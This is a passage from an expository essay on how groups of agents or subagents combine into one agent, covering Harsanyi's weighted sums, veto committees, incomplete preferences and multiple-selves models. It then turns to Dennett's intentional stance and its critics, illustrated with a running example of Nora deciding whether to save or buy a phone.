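Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that relaxing the second condition, so that only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, replaces the dictator with an oligarchy. The oligarchy is a set of voters who decide whenever they agree and who each have a veto.

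A cluster could also accept dictatorship but change the dictator with the situation. If the saver decides on paydays and the spender decides in shops, the choices within each situation are consistent, though choices in different situations may conflict. This partly answers the 2019 post's question of whether switching and voting are equivalent, because switching is voting under a rule that gives the only vote to a different member in each situation.

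### Adding up the members' utilities

In 1955 John Harsanyi asked what a group must look like if both it and its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He assumed that they all face the same lotteries with the same known probabilities, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. He proved that, apart from a constant, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

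U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and none disprefers, we can take all the weights to be positive.

Suppose Nora's saver scores saving everything at 10, a cheap phone at 7 and an expensive one at 0, while her spender scores them at 0, 6 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 10, 13 and 10, so the group buys the cheap phone. If the saver has four times the spender's weight, the totals are 40, 34 and 10, and the group saves. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all the saver's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but doubles its influence, unless we also halve its weight.

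A cluster that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities makes the same choices as a single expected utility maximiser. Harsanyi's result therefore shows how many ideal agents can behave as one, but it assumes that the group satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.

It also fails if the members have different beliefs. Suppose the saver thinks there's an 80% chance that the car will break down, and the spender thinks it's 20%. Some bets on the car affect only the savings, so the spender is indifferent to them. To respect its members' preferences, the group has to choose among these bets as the saver would, using 80%. For bets that affect only the spending money, it has to use 20%. A single maximiser has only one probability for a breakdown, so it can't do both unless one member has no weight. Philippe Mongin proved general results of this kind in 1995.

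The two members could still make a deal. The saver gets control of the money if the car breaks down, and the spender gets it if the car survives, so each thinks it has an 80% chance of getting control. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worked out the general form of such deals. The group maximises a weighted sum, but multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what has happened. If the members start with equal weights, a breakdown makes the saver's weight four times the spender's. To an observer, the breakdown would seem to have changed what Nora values.

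Beliefs can fail to combine even when values don't conflict. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) studies AI agents built from several components, each making its own forecasts. The paper proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links one component's forecasts to another's. For example, one part of Nora might put the chance of a breakdown in December at 20%, while another puts the chance of a breakdown this winter at 10%. Either figure is reasonable alone, but they can't both be right, because a breakdown in December is also a breakdown this winter. Assigning each question to one part settles whose answer to use, but something else has to make the answers agree.

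### Committees with vetoes

In 2019, in *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a system can be safe from money pumps without having any utility function. His model is a committee that makes a trade only if every member accepts it. His later post with Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrates such a committee with two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. They have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
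|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two agents receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Every trade therefore raises both utilities, so no series of trades can leave them with the pizza they started with and less money.

But no utility function describes the pair. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give those two toppings the same utility. By the same reasoning, it would have to give anchovy and pepperoni the same utility. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal too, yet both people prefer pepperoni.

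What they eat also depends on the order of the offers. If they have cheese, they accept whichever of anchovy and pepperoni is offered first, then refuse the other. Someone who saw only the final pizza might wrongly conclude that they had a favourite.

Wentworth claimed that a veto committee can represent any consistent preferences, even very incomplete ones, as long as there are finitely many options. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest committee that works the "order dimension" of the preferences. A similar result holds for gambles. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness was too strong an assumption about economic behaviour. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 that if we drop completeness and keep the other axioms of expected utility, an agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly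 when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in some set.

These theorems don't prove that a committee exists, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prove that people calculate utilities. One reader of Wentworth's post objected that the result depended entirely on requiring unanimity, and that people who talk about parts of the mind usually don't mean that every part has a veto. Gaps in preferences can also come from doubt instead of conflict. In a model by Truman Bewley, an agent has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and prefers an option only if it is better under all of them. Nora might think the chance of a breakdown is between 10% and 20%. Buying the phone is better at 10% and saving is better at 20%, so she can't rank the two, even though she has only one set of wants.

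The members of a cluster, like the cluster itself, can have incomplete preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that the usual unanimity condition ignores members' indecision, and adds the condition that if no member considers A at least as good as B, the group shouldn't either. The two conditions have almost the same consequences when all members have complete preferences, but differ more when some don't. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies the problem for lotteries with known probabilities. In its model, the group and each member have their own set of utility functions, so the group is the same kind of agent as its members.

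### Markets and the missing representative agent

Wentworth's main example was a market. In general, a market doesn't act like a single maximiser, which economists call a representative agent, even though traders compete to remove any opportunity for a sure profit. The market's choices depend on who owns what, which we can't work out from prices and total holdings.

Suppose rice and beans both cost a dollar a kilo. Ana always spends two thirds of her wealth on rice and the rest on beans, and Ben does the opposite.

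| | Ana's wealth | Ben's wealth | Total rice | Total beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | $600 | $300 | 500 kg | 400 kg |
| Market 2 | $300 | $600 | 400 kg | 500 kg |

An outsider offers the first market 110 kg of beans for 100 kg of rice. Ana and Ben can divide the trade however they like, but they refuse it. With the standard utility functions that produce this pattern of spending, at least one of them would be worse off unless they received about 133 kg of beans. For the same reason, they refuse 110 kg of rice for 100 kg of beans in the second market.

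No utility function over the totals can explain both refusals if more food is better. The first refusal implies that 500 kg of rice and 400 kg of beans is at least as good as 400 kg of rice and 510 kg of beans, and therefore better than 400 and 500. The second refusal implies that 400 and 500 is better than 500 and 400. If Ana and Ben divided each extra dollar the same way, the distribution of wealth wouldn't matter and the contradiction would disappear.

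Wentworth thought people were like this too. Selection removes systems that lose resources by going in circles, but he saw no comparable reason for selection to remove systems whose choices depend on their history, as people's often seem to. He hypothesised that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of maximisers in most situations, and suggested that future research might test this.

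### Whether the members would make a deal

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, objected that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. If a market's preferences depend on whether Ana or Ben gets the beans, he argued, its preferences over totals will look incomplete. Wentworth answered that a market with preferences over who gets what would still refuse trades that together benefit everyone. Soares agreed that refusing them would be a loss, and argued that competent members wouldn't accept it.

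Suppose a committee of two is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. The first takes one unit of utility from member 1 and gives three to member 2. The second does the reverse. If each member can veto an offer, member 1 would veto the first and member 2 would veto the second, so neither gains anything. If they commit in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. The committee then acts like a single agent maximising the sum of its members' utilities, since either offer raises that sum by two.

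This persuaded Wentworth that his earlier argument was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell apply the idea to the pizza. John promises not to veto some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto some swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities of the two promises so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. Suppose the deal moves five percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and five from anchovy to pepperoni. John loses 0.05 units on the first change and gains 0.1 on the second, while David gains 0.1 on the first and loses 0.05 on the second. Both are better off, because the net effect is to move five percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni.

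They argue that such a deal is available whenever the committee prefers B to A but can't rank some C against either of them. If no such trio exists, the preferences already fit a utility function. So committees that can make contracts should keep filling the gaps in their preferences until they are utility maximisers.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. The members have to think ahead when they sign the contract, but the pizza model has them judge each later trade by itself. These assumptions are compatible if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets up the deal. The members must also agree about which offers are likely. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though they could then bet on their disagreement. Their bargaining may also fail.

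These conditions matter a great deal for existing agents. Soares accepted that many of today's optimising systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but expected very capable AI to do better. Wentworth replied that organs such as the pancreas and the thalamus would not negotiate side deals over energy. He still bet that most humans are better described as systems that can't be money-pumped than as ideal agents.

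### Incomplete preferences without losses

Petersen's reply, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), concerns a single agent that can't rank some of its options against each other. Suppose Nora prefers a weekend in Lisbon with breakfast to the same weekend without it, but can't rank either against a bicycle. She swaps the weekend with breakfast for the bicycle, and then swaps the bicycle for the weekend without breakfast. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has ended up with an option she likes less than the one she started with.

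Petersen's rule prevents this. At each point the agent considers whole plans, discards those that are worse than another available plan, and never picks a plan that was worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Nora may still swap Lisbon for the bicycle, but she then has to keep it, because the weekend without breakfast was worse than an option she had at the start.

The rule extends one that Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule first eliminates every option worse than some other, and then any option the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. The agent's preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

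Petersen proves that agents who follow the extended rule avoid foreseeable losses under several theories of planning. For agents who make a new plan at every step, the result holds under certainty, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Agents who predict their own later choices and reason backwards from them don't need that restriction. For agents who stick to their first plan, the result follows almost immediately.

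The example of the two offers shows how this fits with Soares's argument. Suppose a single agent uses the two members' utilities as two scales and prefers one plan to another only if it is better on both. Planning to accept whichever offer arrives gives the agent an expected gain of 1 on each scale, so it rules out refusing both. It still can't rank this plan against accepting only the first offer, which gives −0.5 on one scale and 1.5 on the other. Planning ahead therefore avoids the loss even though the agent's preferences remain incomplete. When an offer arrives, the agent can accept without acting against any preference, because it doesn't rank accepting against refusing. On a committee, the member who would lose from the offer would have a reason to veto it at that point, so the committee needs a binding commitment. Petersen's agent needs only to foresee the offers and remember which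 plans it has ruled out.

Wentworth objected that the agent completes its preferences at the moment it chooses a plan, since it then acts as if it ranked the options in that plan's favour. Petersen answered that a choice between unranked options doesn't create a ranking, and that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. He also proved a limit on how far the agent's behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences when it meets choices it had never considered. They disagreed partly because Wentworth wanted to predict what the agent would do once it had started, while Petersen wanted to know which plans were acceptable to it beforehand.

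Philosophers also disagree about what such an agent should do under risk. Suppose Nora must choose between a red box and a blue box without seeing inside. A coin toss has decided which box holds the Lisbon ticket and which holds the bicycle, and the red box also contains a dollar. The red box gives her the same chance of each prize as the blue box, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. But however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the red box's contents to the blue box's, because an extra dollar isn't enough to decide her choice between Lisbon and the bicycle. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must take the red box. A veto committee of expected utility maximisers would also take it, because every member expects slightly more utility from it.

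### A different agent for each day

A cluster can also consist of one agent for each time or situation, with no votes or contracts. Economists have modelled people this way since Robert Strotz's work in 1955. In these models, each self controls only what happens in its own period but also cares about later periods.

Suppose each of Nora's selves values what happens on its own day in full and anything later at half. A phone is worth 6 on the Saturday she buys it, and savings are worth 8 at the end of the month. On payday both are in the future, so they count as 3 and 4, and she prefers to save. On Saturday the phone counts as 6 and the savings still count as 4, so she buys the phone. Neither self has made a mistake by its own standards.

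If payday Nora expects Saturday Nora to share her view, she puts the money in an ordinary account, and Saturday Nora buys the phone. If she foresees that Saturday Nora will want the phone, she can treat her as an opponent in a game and use backward induction, working out the last move first. Leaving the account open is worth 3 to payday Nora, because it leads to the phone. If she can lock the account until the end of the month for a fee worth 0.5, locking it is worth 3.5 after the fee, so she pays. An expected utility maximiser with one fixed utility function would never pay just to lose an option.

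If the situation repeats every month, the game can have more than one solution. Suppose there is no lock and each month has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In one solution, every Saturday self expects the later ones to buy phones whatever she does, so she buys one too. In another, each self expects a single purchase to end the saving for good. Buying then gains her 2 today but loses her 1 in each later month, and she expects nine of those, so she saves. Every self would be better off in the second solution, but the model doesn't show which one Nora will reach. To predict her behaviour, we would also need to know what her selves expect of each other.

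The same method works if one agent controls Nora in shops and another controls her at home. This is the switching design from the 2019 post, except that each agent also takes the other's future choices into account.

### Composite agents in recent theorems

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define an agent differently, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because neural networks learn to predict text by maximising the same quantity.

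They compare two ways of combining the members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Suppose two parts of Nora both give a 90% probability to an evening with friends. Part 1 gives 9% to the gym and 1% to the shops, while part 2 gives 1% to the gym and 9% to the shops.

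| | Friends | Gym | Shops | Average welfare of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

Both parts gain from the logarithmic pool because it moves probability towards the outcome they both favour. Linear pooling is like drawing lots to decide which part runs the evening, and it makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two outcomes. With three or more, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, though for some sets of members no choice of weights achieves this.

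If a member of the group is itself made of parts, joining can also benefit the member but leave one of its parts worse off. For example, a person might be better off in a team that leaves no time for the part of them that wants to sleep.

Another of their theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents which pool back into it. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the parts of a real agent, because we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether Nora's evenings come from two parts or two hundred. Lee and colleagues say that the components in their model needn't correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network. They say the same about their chatbot result, which shows that if training strengthens a friendly persona while keeping overall behaviour almost fixed, it must also strengthen something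 opposed to that persona.

Their members don't bargain, lie or threaten. Richard Ngo, one of the three, wants a theory of agents whose members do, which he calls coalitional agency. He thinks Harsanyi's weighted sum is too rigid. Suppose Nora's saver and spender each want as much of the 500 dollars as possible. Maximizing a weighted sum gives everything to the member with more weight, and if the weights are equal, every split scores the same, so no choice of weights makes an even split the single best outcome. Ngo suggests that members would agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as one member dividing the money and the other choosing a share.

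One critic replied that members who agree on any deal without waste will end up maximising some weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to pick the weights. Another noted that a member who cares only about the expected amount would be happy to get everything half the time. Ngo granted that such a member would accept the gamble, but replied that such deals reward members for misreporting their wants and for backing out once they learn that they will get nothing. His proposal is still a research programme, and he has not yet proved a theorem. *Coalitional agency* also concedes that it is speculative to assume that subagents understand their own situation, and defends the assumption by analogy with conflicts inside people. A comment in *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* raises the practical worry that organisations decay when too many of their parts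 have a say in every decision.

*Hierarchical Agency* proposes testing any such theory by whether a whole made of agents is the same type of object as its parts, so that the theory applies at every level. Harsanyi's sum passes because it combines maximisers into a maximiser, and pooling also passes. A veto committee whose members have complete preferences fails because the committee's preferences are incomplete. It passes if the members' preferences are allowed to be incomplete too.

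*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as an agent if a simpler model that treats the group as one agent is a valid summary of a detailed causal model of its members. The paper first proves that a group isn't an agent in any interesting sense if the relevant low-level mechanisms stay the same however the mechanisms around them change, and the simpler model keeps all the information about what the group responds to. If Nora's saver and spender were fixed habits that never adjusted to anything, and we described her situation in full detail, it would be a mistake to call the two together an agent.

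## The intentional stance

Models of committees and coalitions assume that the members are agents. Daniel Dennett starts without that assumption. He counts a system as having beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent.

### Three ways to predict a system

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) compares three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This works well for a rock sliding down a slope, an example in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. In principle it would also work for the chess computer, but its opponent would have to trace the electricity through every circuit before making a move.

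From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will work as designed. Most people can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance, because the clock may no longer work as its designer intended.

By 1971 the best chess programs were so complicated that even their designers could hardly predict their moves from the code, which is called taking the design stance. But an opponent could still take the intentional stance, by working out the computer's best move and expecting it to play that. Both stances assume that the computer is working properly. The intentional stance also assumes that its design is good, so a prediction can fail because the programmer made a mistake, even if the machine hasn't broken down.

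### From the ideal to a prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the strategy in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. We assume that it has noticed both, wants to eat, and wants to stay alive. We don't need to know anything about its brain or training to make this prediction.

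Dennett gives default rules for attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to a system. We start by assuming that it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A guest at a party will know that the host is in the room, but probably not how many guests wear glasses. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself mostly involve true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar. We also assume that the system wants survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and any bizarre desire again needs a special explanation. Finally, we start by assuming perfect rationality, and lower our estimate where the system's behaviour requires it.

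Suppose Nora's car has been rattling, and she needs it to get to work. She ought to believe that it may break down and want to be able to repair it, so we predict that she will save her 500 dollars. This prediction holds on payday but has usually failed by the end of the month. Dennett says that after such a failure we first adjust the beliefs and desires we attributed to her, and question her rationality only later. Nora may not have noticed the rattle, for example, or she may care more about phones than we thought.

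Dennett starts from the system's needs and surroundings, derives what it should believe and want, and then predicts what it will choose, a prediction that may be wrong. This is almost the reverse of a representation theorem, which starts from the agent's choices. The theory of ideal agents supplies the assumption that the system is rational, and that assumption is worth making where the predictions succeed.

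These predictions also rely on a richer ideal than the theorems do, since the theorems leave open what Nora wants. Dennett fills this gap mainly by appealing to natural selection. Creatures on another planet might look and move like nothing on Earth, but if they evolved, they must respond to at least some common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We could therefore work out what they need and what threatens them, and use this to ascribe beliefs and desires to them without assuming that they have any human feelings.

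Intentional predictions are often imprecise. A chess position may allow many legal moves but only about half a dozen with any merit, so an opponent can ignore most of them without knowing which one the player will choose. We can't predict every trade a stockbroker will make, but we may be confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

We may predict a system's behaviour precisely and still learn little about what is inside it. In another of Dennett's examples, we ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, and predict that more than 900 will answer 35. The prediction would be just as good for Martian mathematicians who could talk to us, because it depends on what the right answer is and whether they can and will give it, not on how they calculate. For this reason Dennett called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology". It presupposes rationality, which psychologists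 have to explain. He compared each use of a word such as "signal" or "command" in brain science to taking out a loan of intelligence, since something must be clever enough to understand the signal. Scientists repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything.

### Lecterns, thermostats and magnetic snakes

One worry is that the intentional stance works for everything. Dennett imagines treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We predict that it will stay put, and it does. He excludes the lectern because the stance has to give us predictions we didn't already have, and we knew what the lectern would do before we chose beliefs and desires to fit.

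A thermostat is harder to exclude. A handy way to predict it is to say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough and doesn't want it any warmer, but an engineer can understand how it works without mentioning beliefs or desires. It is also unclear what the belief would be about, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment.

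Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also learns to check the weather stripping and to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating. Eventually we can't think of any other environment in which it would work, and Dennett would then say that it has beliefs about heat and the room. He thinks the difference between a simple thermostat and a person is enormous but still one of degree.

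beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, discusses a real system that is tempting to treat as an agent even though physicists understand it well. When physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, the spheres formed chains, and the chains formed structures like snakes. If a snake picked up a plastic bead, it began to swim around and capture loose spheres, and it grew and sped up as it did so. The laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid flow explain all of this, but people who watch the videos find it hard not to call the snake hungry.

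Beim Graben treats successful intentional prediction as necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer. This is stricter than Dennett's view in *True Believers*, where reliable prediction from the intentional stance is sufficient. But Dennett's standard may already exclude the snakes. If a snake were hungry in the way a pike is, we would expect it to go round an obstacle to reach a loose sphere, or to return to a spot where it had found many. If it does neither, calling it hungry predicts little beyond what we have already seen.

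### People who reason badly

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) objects that the assumption of rationality misdescribes how we understand mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. We can also explain an astronaut's error by saying that he knew about a nearby asteroid but forgot to allow for it when he set the controls. An ideal reasoner never forgets to use what it knows, so this ordinary explanation makes no sense if "belief" means the belief of an ideal reasoner.

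The same problem affects desires. One of Stich's characters is badly allergic to chocolate and knows that one bite will give him painful hives for a week, but he buys a bar and eats it. He clearly wants the chocolate, but it is hard to argue that he ought to. Nora and her phone are a milder case.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, we stop using the intentional stance when someone is irrational. Dennett wrote in 1971 that as we find more flaws in a creature's reasoning, intentional prediction becomes more cumbersome, until we switch to the design stance. If so, "Nora gives in on Saturdays" describes a fault in her design, much like "the clock runs slow when it is cold". Stich replies that we mention beliefs and desires throughout such explanations, as do psychologists who study errors in reasoning. If these descriptions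 were incoherent, much of that research would be too.

The hard line also depends on departures from rationality being rare, and Stich doubts that natural selection guarantees this. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are safe. Many of its beliefs about berries will be false, but the mistakes will do it little harm where there is plenty of other food. Dennett later worked on such cases himself in *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009), which distinguishes false beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that arise while the system for forming beliefs is working normally.

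On the soft line, we keep the intentional stance but adjust it for known weaknesses in memory and reasoning. This suits Nora much better, since we can say that she wants to save but has poor self-control in shops. Dennett at first worried that any permitted level of error would be arbitrary, like a chess rule allowing a certain number of illegal moves per game. He later accepted that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework of ideal rationality.

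Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one, and it is clearly the better way to describe existing agents. But it reduces what the ideal contributes. The assumption that Nora is rational accounts for most of our prediction if we need only one correction, but if we need a different correction for every shop, we are predicting her behavior from her record.

### Whether we compare others with an ideal or with ourselves

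Stich's own theory doesn't rely on the ideal. When we say that Nora believes her car may break down, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that her car may break down. We know that we make slips in arithmetic, so we easily understand the boy's mistake at the lemonade stand. We find it hard to describe the beliefs of someone who reasons in ways we can't imagine reasoning ourselves.

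Two of his examples support this theory well. Oscar, a safety engineer, has data that logically imply an equation, and every competent engineer knows that the equation is a sign of danger. He fails to stop the operation, and there is an explosion. But the proof that his data imply the equation relies on a theorem that a mathematician discovered only six months later, so we don't blame him for missing it. Otto has memorised a rule that he must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He sees the light but does nothing, and claims that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him. We suspect that he is lying or has a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that an ideal reasoner would have drawn, so the ideal alone doesn't explain why we find only Otto's failure strange.

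But likeness to ourselves is a poor guide to systems that are very different from us. Someone who expected a strong chess computer to make human mistakes would predict it badly. We would expect the creatures on Dennett's distant planet to avoid whatever kills them, even if they shared none of our habits. The predictor's own abilities matter in these cases too, since a weak player who tries to work out the computer's best move may not find it. People probably use both methods and rely more on likeness when they know the other person's weaknesses from their own experience, though experiments would need to test this.

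Stich also doubts that there is a clear fact about what a system ought to believe. When a fly passes a frog, it is unclear whether the frog ought to believe that there is an insect, that there is food, or that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty. For many predictions the choice doesn't matter, since the frog will flick its tongue if it has any of these beliefs. But it matters if we want to predict what the frog will do when someone throws a small pellet past it, and the theory of ideal agents doesn't determine which belief to pick.

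### Good behaviour from a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation just by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. We could predict its replies by treating it as a well-informed speaker who wants to be understood. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

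Nobody could build such a machine. If a human speaker has 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the table needs 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. *True Believers* suggests a reply based on this kind of limit. Dennett argues that his test, though it sounds shallow, severely constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside. The improved thermostat, for example, needed a much more complicated interior with each new ability. A real system that copes with a rich and changing environment has to register the changes and adjust its state to them, and Dennett is willing to call this a representation of the environment.

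This fits with Dennett's remark about the mathematicians. Flexible behaviour is good evidence that a system has some complex internal organisation, but many kinds of organisation could produce it. Dennett illustrates this with two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally's program works quite differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's, but we can predict her actions just as well by attributing all of Mary's beliefs and desires to her, and Dennett treats all three alike.

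Block could answer that his machine only has to be conceivable, because his argument concerns what we mean by intelligence. Dennett helps this side by conceding that we would have to revise our views about believers and moral agents if we discovered that some "people" were puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich points out that the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else, so if predictability were all that mattered, the discovery should change nothing. One could reply that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martians. But to work out whose beliefs they are, we have to know what produces the behaviour, which the test was supposed to let us ignore.

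Dennett's practical reply is enough to set the lookup table aside when modelling existing agents, since no person, animal or market is a lookup table. Sally is a harder case because something like her could exist. We can't tell from successful predictions alone whether Nora works like Ruth or like Sally, and Ruth and Sally might respond differently to a new kind of savings account.

### Whether the pattern is really there

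Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if agency depends on what helps an observer, it may seem to be only a sign of the observer's ignorance. He imagined Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motion of particles, without needing to mention beliefs or desires. It seems to follow that we are believers from our point of view but not from theirs.

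Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. The Martians don't understand the market unless they can see what all those movements have in common.

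Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the phone and learns that her husband will be home within an hour, bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human overhears her and predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including when the car slows down to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no concept of wants and beliefs. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts people's behavior is a fact about those people.

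In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes "pattern" more precise. He considers a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the picture has five black bars. Noise has changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot to say whether it is black or white. Describing the bars and then listing the changed dots takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

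If the noise flips each dot independently, information theory gives the shortest possible average length for the list of exceptions:

| Dots flipped by noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes perhaps a few dozen more bits. So the pattern is still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but it disappears when half are wrong, because mentioning the bars then only makes the description longer.

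To apply the test to Nora, suppose we record on 100 Saturdays whether she buys something, which takes 100 bits. If an account of her beliefs and desires predicts 90 of them correctly, listing the exceptions takes about 47 bits, so the account describes a real pattern if we can state it in fewer than 53. An account that divides her into a saver and a spender might shorten the record as much. Dennett accepts that two patterns can both be present and two interpretations of a person may be about equally good. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. On this view, the question of whether Nora really wants to save may have no answer, even though it is a fact that some descriptions of her predict her behavior better than others.

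Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that we wouldn't find by cutting an object open, but it helps us to represent real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is just as well defined, but useless. This places him between Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs must be structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who held that the pattern exists only in the minds of observers.

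Some philosophers who like this approach want a firmer realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a different test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. For example, one could match the jiggling molecules of a wall to the moves of a chess game, but the matching rule would probably have to be about as long as a record of the game. A rule for reading the moves from a real chessboard is much shorter.

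List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, instead changes the role of prediction. He quotes Dennett's 2009 definition, by which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and thinks it makes agency seem largely in the eye of the beholder. For List, being able to explain a system well by treating it as an agent is evidence that it is one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. He also compares agency to gravity, which we believe in because it explains so much.

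List's version has the advantage that we can be wrong about whether something is an agent. If we discovered that Nora was one of the Martians' puppets, we could say that our evidence of her agency was good but misleading. But List then has to explain what the evidence is evidence for. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, which he treats as representations of how things are and how they should be. Whether a system has such representations depends partly on its internal workings. The comparison with gravity also works better for some systems than for others. No rival theory explains falling objects as well without gravity, whereas physicists can explain the magnetic snakes without hunger. In reply to a similar worry, List rightly says that a low-level description doesn't make a high-level one false, but the case for the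 high-level description then has to rest on what it adds.

### What causes an action

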